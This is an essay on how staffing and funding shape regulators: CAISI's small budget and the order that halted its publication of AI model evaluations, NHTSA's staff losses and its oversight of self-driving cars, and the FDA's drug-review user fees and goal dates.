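An appropriation is money that a legislature grants an agency, usually for a single year. A US federal agency begins requesting money more than twelve months before the budget year starts on 1 October, so it works on several budgets at once. Gates and Szakal (2026) report in *NIST Budget Update* that in June 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, had a plan for spending its 2026 money, a 2027 request before Congress and a 2028 request to prepare.

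A manager therefore has to say how many specialists the agency needs long before anyone knows what the work will be, which is especially hard in AI. The administration drew up CAISI's 2027 budget request before the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) describes these models as a significant jump in the ability of AI to carry out large cyberattacks on its own.

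The money also tends to come late. The president signed the 2026 act that funds NIST on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year it covered, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). If a manager waited for the law before advertising a post, and recruitment took four months, the new engineer would start in late May and work about four months before the fiscal year ended. A post funded for a whole year would then provide about a third of a staff-year. Hiring earlier would have been risky because the president had proposed cutting the agencies in that act by 18% on average, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, and Congress did not settle on much higher figures until January.

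Congress did not finish the 2027 budget on time either. On 1 September 2026 the House passed a stopgap bill to fund the government until 11 December, as Smith (2026) reported in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*. Stopgaps usually hold each programme's funding at the previous year's level and forbid new programmes, so an agency that has asked for more staff cannot yet hire them.

Small specialist teams are the most exposed to sudden cuts. Federal employees usually spend their first year or two on probation, with few rights to appeal a dismissal, so an administration that wants quick savings starts with probationers. Teams in a new field tend to have many recent hires, so a cut that ignores skills can remove the newest skills first. The damage can be much larger than the share of staff lost. If only one person in an office of seven can read the software logs from a crashed car,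 the office can no longer read them once that person leaves.

### How NHTSA oversees carmakers

In the European Union, an authority has to approve a new car model before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet federal standards and start selling them, which is called self-certification. NHTSA checks afterwards: it tests some vehicles, collects complaints and crash reports, investigates possible defects and, if necessary, orders a recall. A staff shortage at NHTSA therefore rarely delays sales, but it can keep defective cars on the road longer.

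The federal standards cover very little of what makes a self-driving car safe. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in vehicles that no human will ever drive, according to Covington (2026), a law firm's review of recent vehicle regulation. Such vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance. The standard does not address whether the software brakes at the right moment, which NHTSA calls "an independent question". If state law allows, a company can install its software in an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals and put it on the road without any federal review of how well it drives.

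NHTSA reviews some vehicles in advance, when a company asks for an exemption from the standards. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds vehicles with no manual controls and needs an exemption from parts of eight standards before it can charge for rides. NHTSA generally has to conclude that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. In these cases, a shortage of reviewers delays the company.

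### What NHTSA lost

In February 2025 NHTSA laid off 4% of its roughly 800 staff, or about 32 people, in a government-wide dismissal of probationary employees (Shepardson, 2025, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says*). The Office of Automation Safety, which deals with self-driving technology, lost three of its seven people. If the dismissals had been random across the agency, that office would have had about a 1 in 500 chance of losing three or more.

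Probation could explain the pattern if the office had hired most of its people recently, but so could deliberate targeting. *Musk's DOGE is laying off workers at the auto safety agency* (Condon, 2025) reports that a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, made the cuts, and that Musk had accused NHTSA of holding back self-driving technology with its investigations and recalls. NHTSA had open investigations into Tesla at the time. That gives Musk a motive, but Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture also requires evidence of intent, such as a record of who chose the employees to lay off and why.

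NHTSA replied that the cuts were "modest", that it had kept the posts critical to its mission, and that it was still considerably larger than four years earlier, having grown by 30% under President Biden. The claim about size was correct in February, since growth of 30% to about 800 implies a starting level of about 615, and the layoffs left about 768. But the agency kept shrinking. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), an article that draws on a Congressional Research Service report, gives a peak of 790 employees in 2024 and 554 in January 2026. This 30% fall left the agency about a tenth smaller than before the expansion. The February layoffs account for only about 32 of the 236 lost staff.

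Congress also cut NHTSA's funding. The president's 2026 budget asked for 6.8% less than before, and the final act provided $23 million less than the president requested.

At a 2026 hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said that NHTSA had lost 25% of its staff and that its automated driving office had at one point "just four people". Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who testified, said the office could fit in a McDonald's. Cantwell also said that NHTSA had launched 41% fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024, according to the committee's *Cantwell Warns Trump Administration Gutting of NHTSA Puts Americans at Risk*.

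The drop in investigations is larger than the drop in staff. If each employee had kept opening cases at the same rate, a 30% loss spread over the year would have reduced new investigations by less than 30%. Perhaps the more experienced people left, or those who stayed had to take over other duties. The agency's new leaders may also have wanted fewer investigations. A comparison of two years can't separate these causes, and Cantwell opposes the administration, so the figure is only suggestive.

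Less partisan evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress. It found that workforce reductions at the National Nuclear Security Administration had cut back the agency's oversight of nuclear material security, as Newhouse (2026) reported in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*. Like NHTSA, the agency had lost more staff than it had recently added. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, this happened while the agency had its largest workload since the Cold War.

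### Which of NHTSA's delays came from the cuts

It is harder to show that exemption decisions slowed down. Zoox applied in September 2025. NHTSA asked for public comments in March 2026, received more than a hundred by 10 April, and had not decided by the middle of the year. That is a long wait for a company with vehicles ready to use. But the cuts cannot be the only reason for the wait, since Covington describes the exemption process as "long viewed as a roadblock" for manufacturers.

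Between 2012 and 2015 Congress ordered NHTSA to write 22 safety rules. By 2022 the agency had finished six, all after the legal deadline. In December 2024, when its staff was near its peak, it still had 19 rules outstanding from the transport acts of 2012, 2015 and 2021. Legislators have blamed a lack of resources, which is probably part of the reason, but federal rulemaking also involves several rounds of notice and comment that extra staff can shorten only so much.

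The smaller NHTSA could still write rules quickly when its leaders wanted them. On 3 June 2026 it published 14 final rules that removed obsolete text from the vehicle standards. Deleting old text is much easier than writing a new safety requirement, but it still takes lawyers' and engineers' time. Under a presidential order, agencies must take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulatory one, so a large part of NHTSA's remaining capacity may go to work that Congress did not ask for.

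In the first half of 2026 NHTSA proposed four changes to adapt its standards to vehicles without manual controls, on matters such as windscreen wipers and the display of gear positions. These changes should save the agency time later, because companies won't need exemptions from a standard that no longer assumes a human driver, and the agency won't have to review the same question for each company.

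NHTSA also continued to investigate self-driving companies. On 6 May 2026 it opened an investigation into Avride after crashes in Texas in which the software had trouble changing lanes or responding to other vehicles and stationary objects. Agency staff had reviewed footage of several incidents and reports Avride had filed under a standing order that requires dozens of companies to report crashes. The order helps NHTSA find cases cheaply because the companies gather the data. But a report only leads to an investigation if someone at NHTSA has time to read it and can tell whether the software was at fault.

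### What CAISI can do with its budget

The government set up the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026, after an executive order required the government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most documents about its budget use the earlier name.

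CAISI tests models for abilities such as hacking or helping someone build biological or nuclear weapons, as Johnson describes in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic take part voluntarily. No company needs CAISI's approval to release a model, so a staff shortage leads to fewer or shallower tests rather than a backlog of applications.

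Congress gave CAISI $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, so NIST could give CAISI less than $10 million and still follow the instruction.

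A $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology, brought CAISI's budget to about $15 million in 2026. The loan covers only 2025 and 2026. Unless NIST finds money elsewhere, a stopgap budget that holds funding at the 2026 level would leave CAISI with a third less to spend in 2027, even though Congress has not voted for a cut.

IFP estimated what CAISI would need to carry out the tasks the government had given it, most of them in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Its analysts based their staffing estimates for each task on conversations with people at leading evaluation organisations and on staff levels at similar bodies. They budgeted about $350,000 a year per person, a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits, offices and other running costs. They added 10% for further overheads, and on top of that 10% for contractors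 and grants and 8% for computing.

The estimate was $26 million a year for a limited CAISI and $84 million for a fully equipped one. The limited version could run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks and write some standards, but it would have little capacity to work with industry or the intelligence agencies. The full version could test more models, more often and for more risks. Its largest expense would be $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards, and running the tests and monitoring the field would cost another $13.7 million.

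The table compares these estimates with the sums that Congress and the president have proposed. The last column divides each sum by $350,000 to give the maximum number of staff it could fund if nothing were spent on contractors or extra computing.

| Yearly budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for 2026 | 29 |
| $15 million | Appropriation plus the loan, 2026 | 43 |
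| $20 million | Bill approved by the House science committee | 57 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited version | 74 |
| $28 million | President's request for 2027 | 80 |
| $84 million | IFP's full version | 240 |
| $100 million | Representative Obernolte's estimate | 286 |

IFP's figures are rough. Its analysts acknowledge that using a single salary for everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. The computing allowance, less than $6 million in the full version, may also prove too low as tests of AI agents get longer. IFP also wants CAISI to grow, and it signed a letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) that urged Congress to increase NIST's funding. Still, CAISI's 2026 budget was a little over half the cost of the limited version, and the estimate would have to be badly wrong for $15 million to cover everything on the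 list.

### What Congress has done so far

The president's budget for 2027 would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal (IFP gives the new figure as $27 million). That is slightly more than IFP's limited version would need. But the same budget would cut NIST's laboratory funding, which includes CAISI, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House's draft would cut it slightly further, to $725.4 million. Even if CAISI gets the full increase, the money will have to come from NIST's other laboratory work. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its 2027 bills until 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, and the two chambers still had to agree on a final version.

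A separate bill, by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would establish CAISI in law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The $20 million is $8 million below the president's request. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. The committee's chairman also favoured more than $20 million but did not want to endanger the bill.

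Obernolte withdrew another amendment, which would have removed a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire. If the cap stays and proves too low, a larger budget will not let CAISI hire enough of the people that testing needs most. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", but that the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. Kratsios wants to recruit them for limited "tours of duty". That should make hiring easier, but each person would leave at about the time they know the job well.

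CAISI's budget is small because of choices by Congress and NIST, not a lack of money. In 2026 Congress reserved $405.3 million of NIST's research account for projects that individual members had requested, about 40 times what it gave CAISI. According to IFP, NIST's leaders also have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of the account, though the 2026 act forbids them to cut any programme that Congress listed unless the committees approve. But IFP's limited version would have cost $11 million more than CAISI had, an increase equal to 1.3% of NIST's laboratory funding.

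### The order to stop publishing

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that found security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports more than 40 published evaluations in total, though that count may include tests whose results CAISI never released.

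On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The head of the NSA decides when developers and researchers may see the results. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's work but asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In November the centre was still not publishing its research, according to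 the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

Lack of money does not explain this. CAISI had the same appropriation before and after the reported order, the White House was asking Congress to more than double it, and putting a finished report online costs very little. One argument for keeping some results secret is that a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer systems could help attackers. That argument is less convincing for flaws in a model that anyone can download, because its users need the warning.

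CAISI has no legal powers, so publication was one of the few ways a bad result could have consequences for a developer. Secrecy also makes it harder to judge how good CAISI's tests are. If Congress grants the $28 million, outsiders will see that the centre has grown but not whether it examines models more thoroughly.

Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through a company. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, the first benchmark from the partnership it began with the centre in February 2025. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject,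 and Scale supplied expertise and capacity to build the test.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director has been acting head of the centre since. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three more senior officials to the White House, under Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Losing two directors and three senior officials in one year is a large loss of experience for a centre whose 2026 budget could pay for at most 43 people, and a bigger appropriation would not have prevented it.

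Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. That would be capture, but there is little evidence so far that AI companies asked for the halt. OpenAI publicly urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, though a company's lobbyists may say something different in private. Other observers think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

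## User fees in US drug review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets most of its money for reviewing new drugs from the companies that make them. It charges far more than California's vehicle permit office, and each year it adjusts the total for inflation and workload. In return for the fees, the FDA has promised to decide at least 90% of applications by a set date, known as the goal date. The fees began with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), so economists have been able to compare drug reviews before and after.

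### Slow reviews before 1992

To get a new prescription drug approved, a company submits its clinical trial results, laboratory studies and manufacturing details to the FDA, where doctors, statisticians and chemists review them. In 1992 this review took more than 29 months on average, and 70% of new medicines were approved abroad first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber is a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the user-fee law, but few people dispute that reviews were slow. The *Primer* from American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, also describes long backlogs and unpredictable timelines.

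Drug companies had resisted earlier proposals for fees because they feared the government would cut the FDA's appropriation by the same amount, leaving them to pay for the same slow service. To address this, the 1992 law added the fees to the appropriation, and the FDA accepted deadlines in exchange. The first five years of fees were meant to pay for about 600 more staff.

### How the FDA sets its fees

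Every summer the FDA calculates how much to collect in user fees for the fiscal year that starts in October. It begins with most of the previous year's target and makes adjustments set by law. The table shows the steps for fiscal 2026, taken from the FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan*.

| Step | Amount (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Base, carried over from the previous year | $1,434.4 million |
| Inflation, at 5.03% | $72.2 million |
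| Hiring and keeping specialists | $4.0 million |
| Growth in workload | $0 |
| New posts agreed in the last renewal | $4.9 million |
| Change to the cash reserve | $0 |
| Other direct costs of new projects | $40.6 million |
| Target | $1,556.0 million |

The next year's base is this target excluding the last two adjustments, or $1,515.4 million, so most increases carry forward. If applications keep rising, the workload adjustment adds money for more reviewers without a new vote in Congress. California's permit office has no such adjustment and has to ask the legislature for more money.

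The FDA then raises 20% of the target from application fees, which companies pay when they submit a drug for review, and 80% from program fees, which they pay every year for each prescription product already approved. Different strengths of the same drug count as separate products, up to five per application. In fiscal 2026 the program fee was $442,213, which implies that companies paid it for about 2,815 products.

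The rates from October 2026 are slightly lower. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists an application fee of $4,600,753 if approval requires clinical data and half that if it does not, plus a program fee of $416,857. A company normally pays no application fee for a drug that treats only a rare disease, and a small business can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application. At the FDA's average cost of about $236,000 per staff-year, the full application fee pays for more than 19 staff-years, while California's permit fee pays for 27 hours of staff time.

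Relying mainly on program fees keeps the FDA's income steady even though the number of applications can change sharply from year to year. Standard applications for drugs with a previously approved ingredient fell from 72 in fiscal 2021 to 44 in 2022, then returned to 72. If the agency had depended on application fees alone, it might have had to lose reviewers in 2022 and replace them a year later.

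According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency's drug review program cost $1.76 billion in fiscal 2025, of which user fees covered $1.36 billion, or about 77%.

### The floor under public funding

Two legal conditions prevent Congress from funding drug review entirely through industry fees. The FDA may keep the fees only if its general appropriation stays at or above the 1997 level, adjusted for inflation. It may spend them only if it also spends a minimum amount of appropriated money on drug review. That minimum is the $148 million it spent in 1997, adjusted for consumer prices, or $303.3 million in fiscal 2027.

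The second condition sets a low minimum, because the cost of drug review has grown much faster than consumer prices. The FDA expects to spend about $1.49 billion in fees in fiscal 2027. If it added only the required minimum of taxpayer money, that money would make up 17% of the total.

The spending floor for drug review can also reduce funding for the FDA's other work. The FDA acknowledges that it may cut other activities to meet the minimum in years when Congress does not cover inflation and mandatory pay rises. A tight budget could affect the agency's oversight of food, cosmetics and tobacco more than drug review, because the law protects spending on drug review.

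The FDA's fee income still depends on the yearly budget. Program fees fall due on 1 October or just after Congress passes an appropriations act that allows the agency to collect them, whichever is later. A late budget can therefore delay four-fifths of the fee income. To cover such delays, the FDA must keep a reserve of 10 to 14 weeks' spending.

### Negotiating with industry

The FDA's power to charge fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the agency and the drug industry negotiate the size of the fees and the agency's "performance goals", as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. The goals go into a commitment letter, and Congress passes a law that sets the fees and lists what they may pay for.

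Under the current letter, the FDA aims to act on 90% of standard applications for novel drugs within ten months. For priority applications, which are for drugs that could significantly improve on existing treatment, it has six months. Both periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the limits are 12 and eight months from submission. A refusal meets the goal just as an approval does. The Chamber gives today's median approval times as 12 and eight months, the same as the limits, and many decisions come shortly before the deadline.

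Minutes published by the FDA (2026) list ten agency officials and seven industry negotiators at a meeting on 26 March 2026. Four of the negotiators worked for Amgen, Pfizer, Vertex and Bayer, and the other three for the industry's two main trade associations, PhRMA and BIO. The two sides worked through the letter passage by passage. In one case, the agency accepted a revision that industry had proposed.

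Consumer groups had a smaller role. On 20 April, at the sixth consultation meeting, the FDA (2026) gave them an overview of the proposed agreement. They liked some of the patient safety ideas but raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data. They had earlier chances to comment but did not negotiate the text, whereas BIO (2026) calls itself "a lead industry negotiator".

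The FDA published the draft letter for fiscal 2028 to 2032 in August 2026. It would generally keep existing review times, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Proposes PDUFA VIII and GDUFA IV Changes*. It would also add meetings about factory problems, a common reason for refusing an otherwise promising drug. In the drug regulation column *Watchdog Wednesday*, Hobbs (2026) called it the first deal in thirty years to be shorter, cost less and involve less hiring than the one before it.

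The FDA must send its final proposal to Congress by 15 January 2027, and the current law expires on 30 September, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections. A senior FDA official did not expect this to affect the renewal, according to *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Hobbs thought industry would still have to help get the bill passed. If Congress misses the deadline, the FDA will have no authority to collect new fees, and its reserve will last only a few months.

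### Faster approval: more staff or a different paymaster?

Drug approvals became much faster after 1992, but the user-fee law had brought in more staff, a new source of money and deadlines all at once. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (*Health Affairs*, 2003), Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues tried to separate the effect of more staff from that of the new funding source. They compared review times for drugs from 1977 to 2000 with the number of FDA staff. Because the data included many years before the fees, they could see whether reviews also sped up when appropriations paid for the extra staff.

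Review times were about 3.3 months shorter for each additional 100 staff. With staff numbers held constant, the source of the money made no clear difference. This suggests that Congress could have achieved much of the improvement by appropriating the same amount. It is also evidence against the idea that fee-funded reviewers rush applications to please the companies that pay the fees, though the study measured speed, not whether reviewers had become more lenient.

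Approval times were already falling before the user fee law. In *Industry Funding of the FDA*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005) estimated that earlier trend and compared it with what followed, to see how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. The average approval time fell from about 24 months when the fees began to about 14 months a decade later, and they attributed roughly two-thirds of the fall to the user fee laws.

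The two studies are compatible, since one measures the law's effect and the other examines which part of the law produced it. But the staffing estimate cannot hold for every number of recruits. Applied to the 600 people the first fees were meant to fund, it predicts that waiting time would fall by nearly 20 months, twice the drop that Berndt and colleagues found. The first extra reviewers probably cleared a backlog, leaving less waiting time for later ones to remove.

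### Did faster review make drugs less safe?

Berndt and colleagues also compared the share of new drugs that manufacturers later withdrew for safety reasons. They found no statistically significant difference between drugs from before the fees and drugs from the first ten years after.

This is reassuring, but withdrawals are too rare to show whether faster review makes approved drugs less safe. Suppose the FDA approves 300 new drugs in a decade and safety problems force nine of them (3%) off the market. If faster review raised the risk by half, the expected number would be 13 or 14. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of four or five between two decades, so a study of this size would probably miss the increase. Counting withdrawals also misses the many harmful drugs that stay on sale with a stronger warning.

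Olson (2008), in *The Risk We Bear*, used a more sensitive measure. She counted reports to the FDA of serious adverse reactions to new drugs approved in the 1990s and early 2000s, including reactions that led to hospital treatment or death. Drugs with shorter reviews had more such reports, even after she allowed for other differences between the drugs.

Doctors report only some of the drug reactions they see, and they may pay more attention to a drug that is new or in the news. The FDA also gives its fastest reviews to drugs for serious illnesses, and patients with those illnesses are more likely to end up in hospital whatever they take. Olson's statistical controls reduce these problems but cannot remove them. The result is still plausible, because American reviewers can learn less from foreign patients' experience than they could when most drugs reached other countries first. The Chamber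 says that about 70% of new medicines are now approved first in the United States, so the first large group of patients to take a drug is more often American.

Even if faster review does cause some harm, it may still save more lives than it costs. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to put both effects on one scale in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*. They estimated what earlier sales were worth to patients and manufacturers, then converted the total into years of life at $100,000 each:

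- Manufacturers gained $7 billion to $11 billion.
- Patients gained $7 billion to $20 billion, depending on how much companies with patents could charge.
- The combined gain of $14 billion to $31 billion was equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.
- At the very most, drugs that manufacturers later withdrew for safety reasons cost 56,000 years of life.

On these figures, the smallest estimate of the benefit is two and a half times the largest estimate of the harm. The harm estimate is too high in one respect, because it counts all the damage from the withdrawn drugs as caused by the fee laws, even though some of those drugs would have reached patients under the old system too. But it also omits harm from drugs that stayed on the market, and Olson's reports cover many of those. The benefit estimate assumes that what people and insurers pay for a drug at least partly reflects how much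 it helps, which is doubtful for some drugs.

Together, the four studies make a good case for paying for more reviewers. The case for charging industry for those reviewers is much weaker, because the staffing study found that money appropriated by Congress worked about as well as fees.

### The case for capture

The FDA keeps the application fee if it reviews a drug and rejects it, so it is unlikely to approve a drug because the maker has paid, which is the simplest objection to user fees. A company pays the fee on submission and gets 75% back only if the FDA refuses to accept the file for review or the company withdraws it before acceptance. After acceptance, the FDA may grant a refund if it has done no substantial work.

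Program fees give the FDA little financial reason to approve more products, even though each approved product brings a new yearly payment. The agency sets its revenue target first and then divides it by the expected number of products. With 2,815 products paying, one more would lower the fee per product by about $157 and leave the target unchanged.

The negotiations over the fee law are a more serious concern. The FDA gets three-quarters of its drug review money through this law, which expires every five years, and the companies it regulates help to write the terms. Those terms are mostly about speed. The FDA performance report leaves out drug safety monitoring after approval because the fee program has no goals for it. Managers who must explain every missed deadline to Congress have a reason to move staff toward work with deadlines.

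For the first ten years, the FDA could not use fees to monitor the safety of drugs after approval. Companies were paying for faster decisions and wanted the money spent on that. As a result, the part of the agency that approved drugs grew much faster than the part that watched for harm after approval.

Congress later loosened this restriction. In 2002 it allowed fees to pay for monitoring during a drug's first two or three years on the market, and in 2007 it removed the time limit. Fees now fund about 90% of the staff-years that the office tracking side effects after approval spends on the fee program. Fees still cannot pay for checks on advertising once a drug is on sale, or for most factory inspections unrelated to an application.

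By Carpenter and Moss's standard, user fees are at best a partial case of regulatory capture. Industry clearly influenced the terms, and the early ban on spending the fees on safety suited it. But patients also wanted faster approval, especially people with AIDS, who had protested against the FDA's delays in the late 1980s. This makes it hard to show that the deadlines moved policy away from the public interest. Congress also widened the permitted uses of the fees within a decade. The fees seem to have given companies a say in which work the FDA measures and funds, but there is little sign that companies can buy a particular decision.

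Critics also have to compare the fees with a realistic alternative. If Congress abolished them and didn't replace the money, the review queues of 1992 could return. FDA records don't include the patients who died before a drug became available, though applicants can show how long they waited.

### Whether fees protected staff in 2025

On 27 March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, announced layoffs of roughly 18% of the FDA's workforce. An acting commissioner and a small group drew up the list without involving the directors of the FDA's centers and offices, according to BioCentury's *FDA hit by massive cuts* (2025). The department said it would spare drug reviewers and inspectors.

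The FDA kept its reviewers but dismissed many of their support staff. FDA Law Blog's *Reports Document FDA Review Delays* (2025) relays an account of reviewers doing their own work without that support while also filling in for senior leaders who had left. One reviewer said, "We don't have the bandwidth." The agency also reportedly dismissed most of its fee negotiators a few months before talks on the renewal were to begin.

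The FDA's yearly figures for time spent on the fee program show the effect. The table gives the total staff-years paid for by fees and appropriations.

| Office | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Drugs (leads the reviews) | 1,334 | 1,313 | −2% |
| Pharmaceutical Quality (manufacturing reviews) | 460 | 443 | −4% |
| Surveillance and Epidemiology (safety after approval) | 266 | 268 | +1% |
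| Communications, drug center | 54 | 50 | −8% |
| Executive Programs, drug center | 65 | 52 | −21% |
| Pharmaceutical Quality Operations (inspections) | 155 | 128 | −18% |

The main review office lost little, while two support offices lost more. Inspections, which get about 70% of their funding from appropriations, also fell sharply despite the department's assurance. This pattern fits the idea that fees offer some protection, but the department had also singled out reviewers to keep, and it might have done so regardless of how the FDA paid them.

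These figures probably understate the losses, because the fiscal year was half over when the layoffs began. The FDA expected its fee-funded payroll to fall from $972 million in fiscal 2025 to $910 million in 2026. If the average cost of an employee rises by 4%, as it did the year before, that money will pay for about 10% fewer people.

The FDA had enough fee money. It had planned to hire 82 people for the fee program in fiscal 2025 but hired only 24, because a government-wide hiring pause kept it from advertising jobs to outside applicants. Its unspent fees grew from $297 million to $414 million over the year, and it forecast about $600 million by the end of fiscal 2026. That would put its reserve over the legal maximum, so it expected to have to lower its fees. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* reports that the 2027 rates fell even though the base revenue rose by almost 6%. The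 lower rates were probably due to the excess reserve.

Companies had paid for reviewers the FDA was not allowed to recruit, and they got some of the money back as a discount. Taxpayers saved nothing on those positions, because the agency can spend the fees only on drug review. User fees can protect an agency from a legislature that grants too little money, but fee-paid reviewers are still federal employees, and the president's administration decides whether the agency may hire or keep them.

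### Goal dates after the layoffs

In June 2025 the FDA missed its deadline for deciding on a drug for a potentially life-threatening hereditary disorder. The manufacturer, KalVista, said the agency had cited "heavy workload and limited resources". Axios' *DOGE cuts cause FDA to delay decision on hereditary disease drug* (2025) described the delay as apparently the first caused by DOGE's staff cuts. The FDA approved the drug soon after, in early July.

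An earlier case is harder to interpret. The FDA was due to decide in January 2025 on elamipretide, Stealth BioTherapeutics' drug for Barth syndrome, a rare genetic disease. After the company sent more data, the agency extended the date to 29 April, then missed it, according to Gibson Dunn's *Missed PDUFA Targets*. The FDA rejected the drug in May, then approved it in September on condition of further study. Losing staff may have slowed the decision, but the reviewers also had to make a difficult judgement about the evidence.

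The FDA missed 11% of its goal dates in the third quarter of 2025, against an average of 4%, according to an analysis by the investment bank RBC Capital Markets summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. Refusals rose to 15% of decisions. A quarter has only a few dozen decisions of interest to investors, so the rise in missed dates may come from a handful of drugs. If there were 50 decisions, 11% would be five or six missed dates, instead of the usual two.

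The FDA's own record looks better. It met all ten of its review goals for applications submitted in fiscal 2024 and decided 65 of 69 applications for novel drugs on time. Many of these reviews ended after the layoffs, since a decision on a standard application submitted in September 2024 was not due until about September 2025. An Endpoints News analysis, summarised in *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* by the consultancy The FDA Group, also found that review times mostly stayed steady in 2025. The FDA Group warned that the agency now had much less margin for error.

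For applications submitted in fiscal 2025, the FDA was meeting eight of the ten goals at the end of September 2025. It missed the other two because of one late review in each. The FDA blamed unusually high staff losses, but both categories were so small that one late review was enough to miss the 90% goal. These early figures also include few of the hardest reviews. The agency had finished reviewing only four of the 30 standard applications for novel drugs, and most of the rest were due in 2026. Its next performance report will have the final count.

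The strain was clearer in work that attracts less attention. The FDA fell behind on answering companies that wanted to restart halted trials, and on reviewing plans to test whether patients can use a product correctly. Its center for vaccines and other biological products missed the deadline for a report on its safety monitoring system, citing loss of staff. Meanwhile, requests for advance approval of manufacturing changes were a third above their five-year average. An agency can meet nearly all of its best-known deadlines for a while by letting other work slip, so on-time decisions are a poor early warning of a staff shortage.

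American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* identifies staff turnover as a central risk for the next agreement, because the FDA needs experienced reviewers, statisticians and inspectors to meet its commitments. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the draft letter would let the FDA extend a goal date once at its own discretion. An understaffed team could use the extra time to finish a review properly. But if the FDA counts reviews against the extended date, its on-time rate could stay above 90% while companies and patients wait longer.

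## Review deadlines and approval by default

A deadline adds no staff time, so if an agency has too few reviewers, the deadline only affects which cases they work on first, usually those due soonest. In drug review, reviewers settle the wording of the label, including its warnings, in the last weeks before the goal date, so a review that has run late leaves less time for that work.

If questions remain on the last day of a review, the agency must either decide late or decide on incomplete evidence. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, argue that outsiders can see a late decision more easily than a bad approval. Everyone notices a missed date, and the agency may lose money over it, whereas a bad approval comes to light years later, if ever. Suppose another month of reviewing a drug has a 2% chance of uncovering a serious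 hazard. Managers who take the month will certainly have to explain the delay, while those who approve the drug on time run a small risk of a scandal that may break after they have left.

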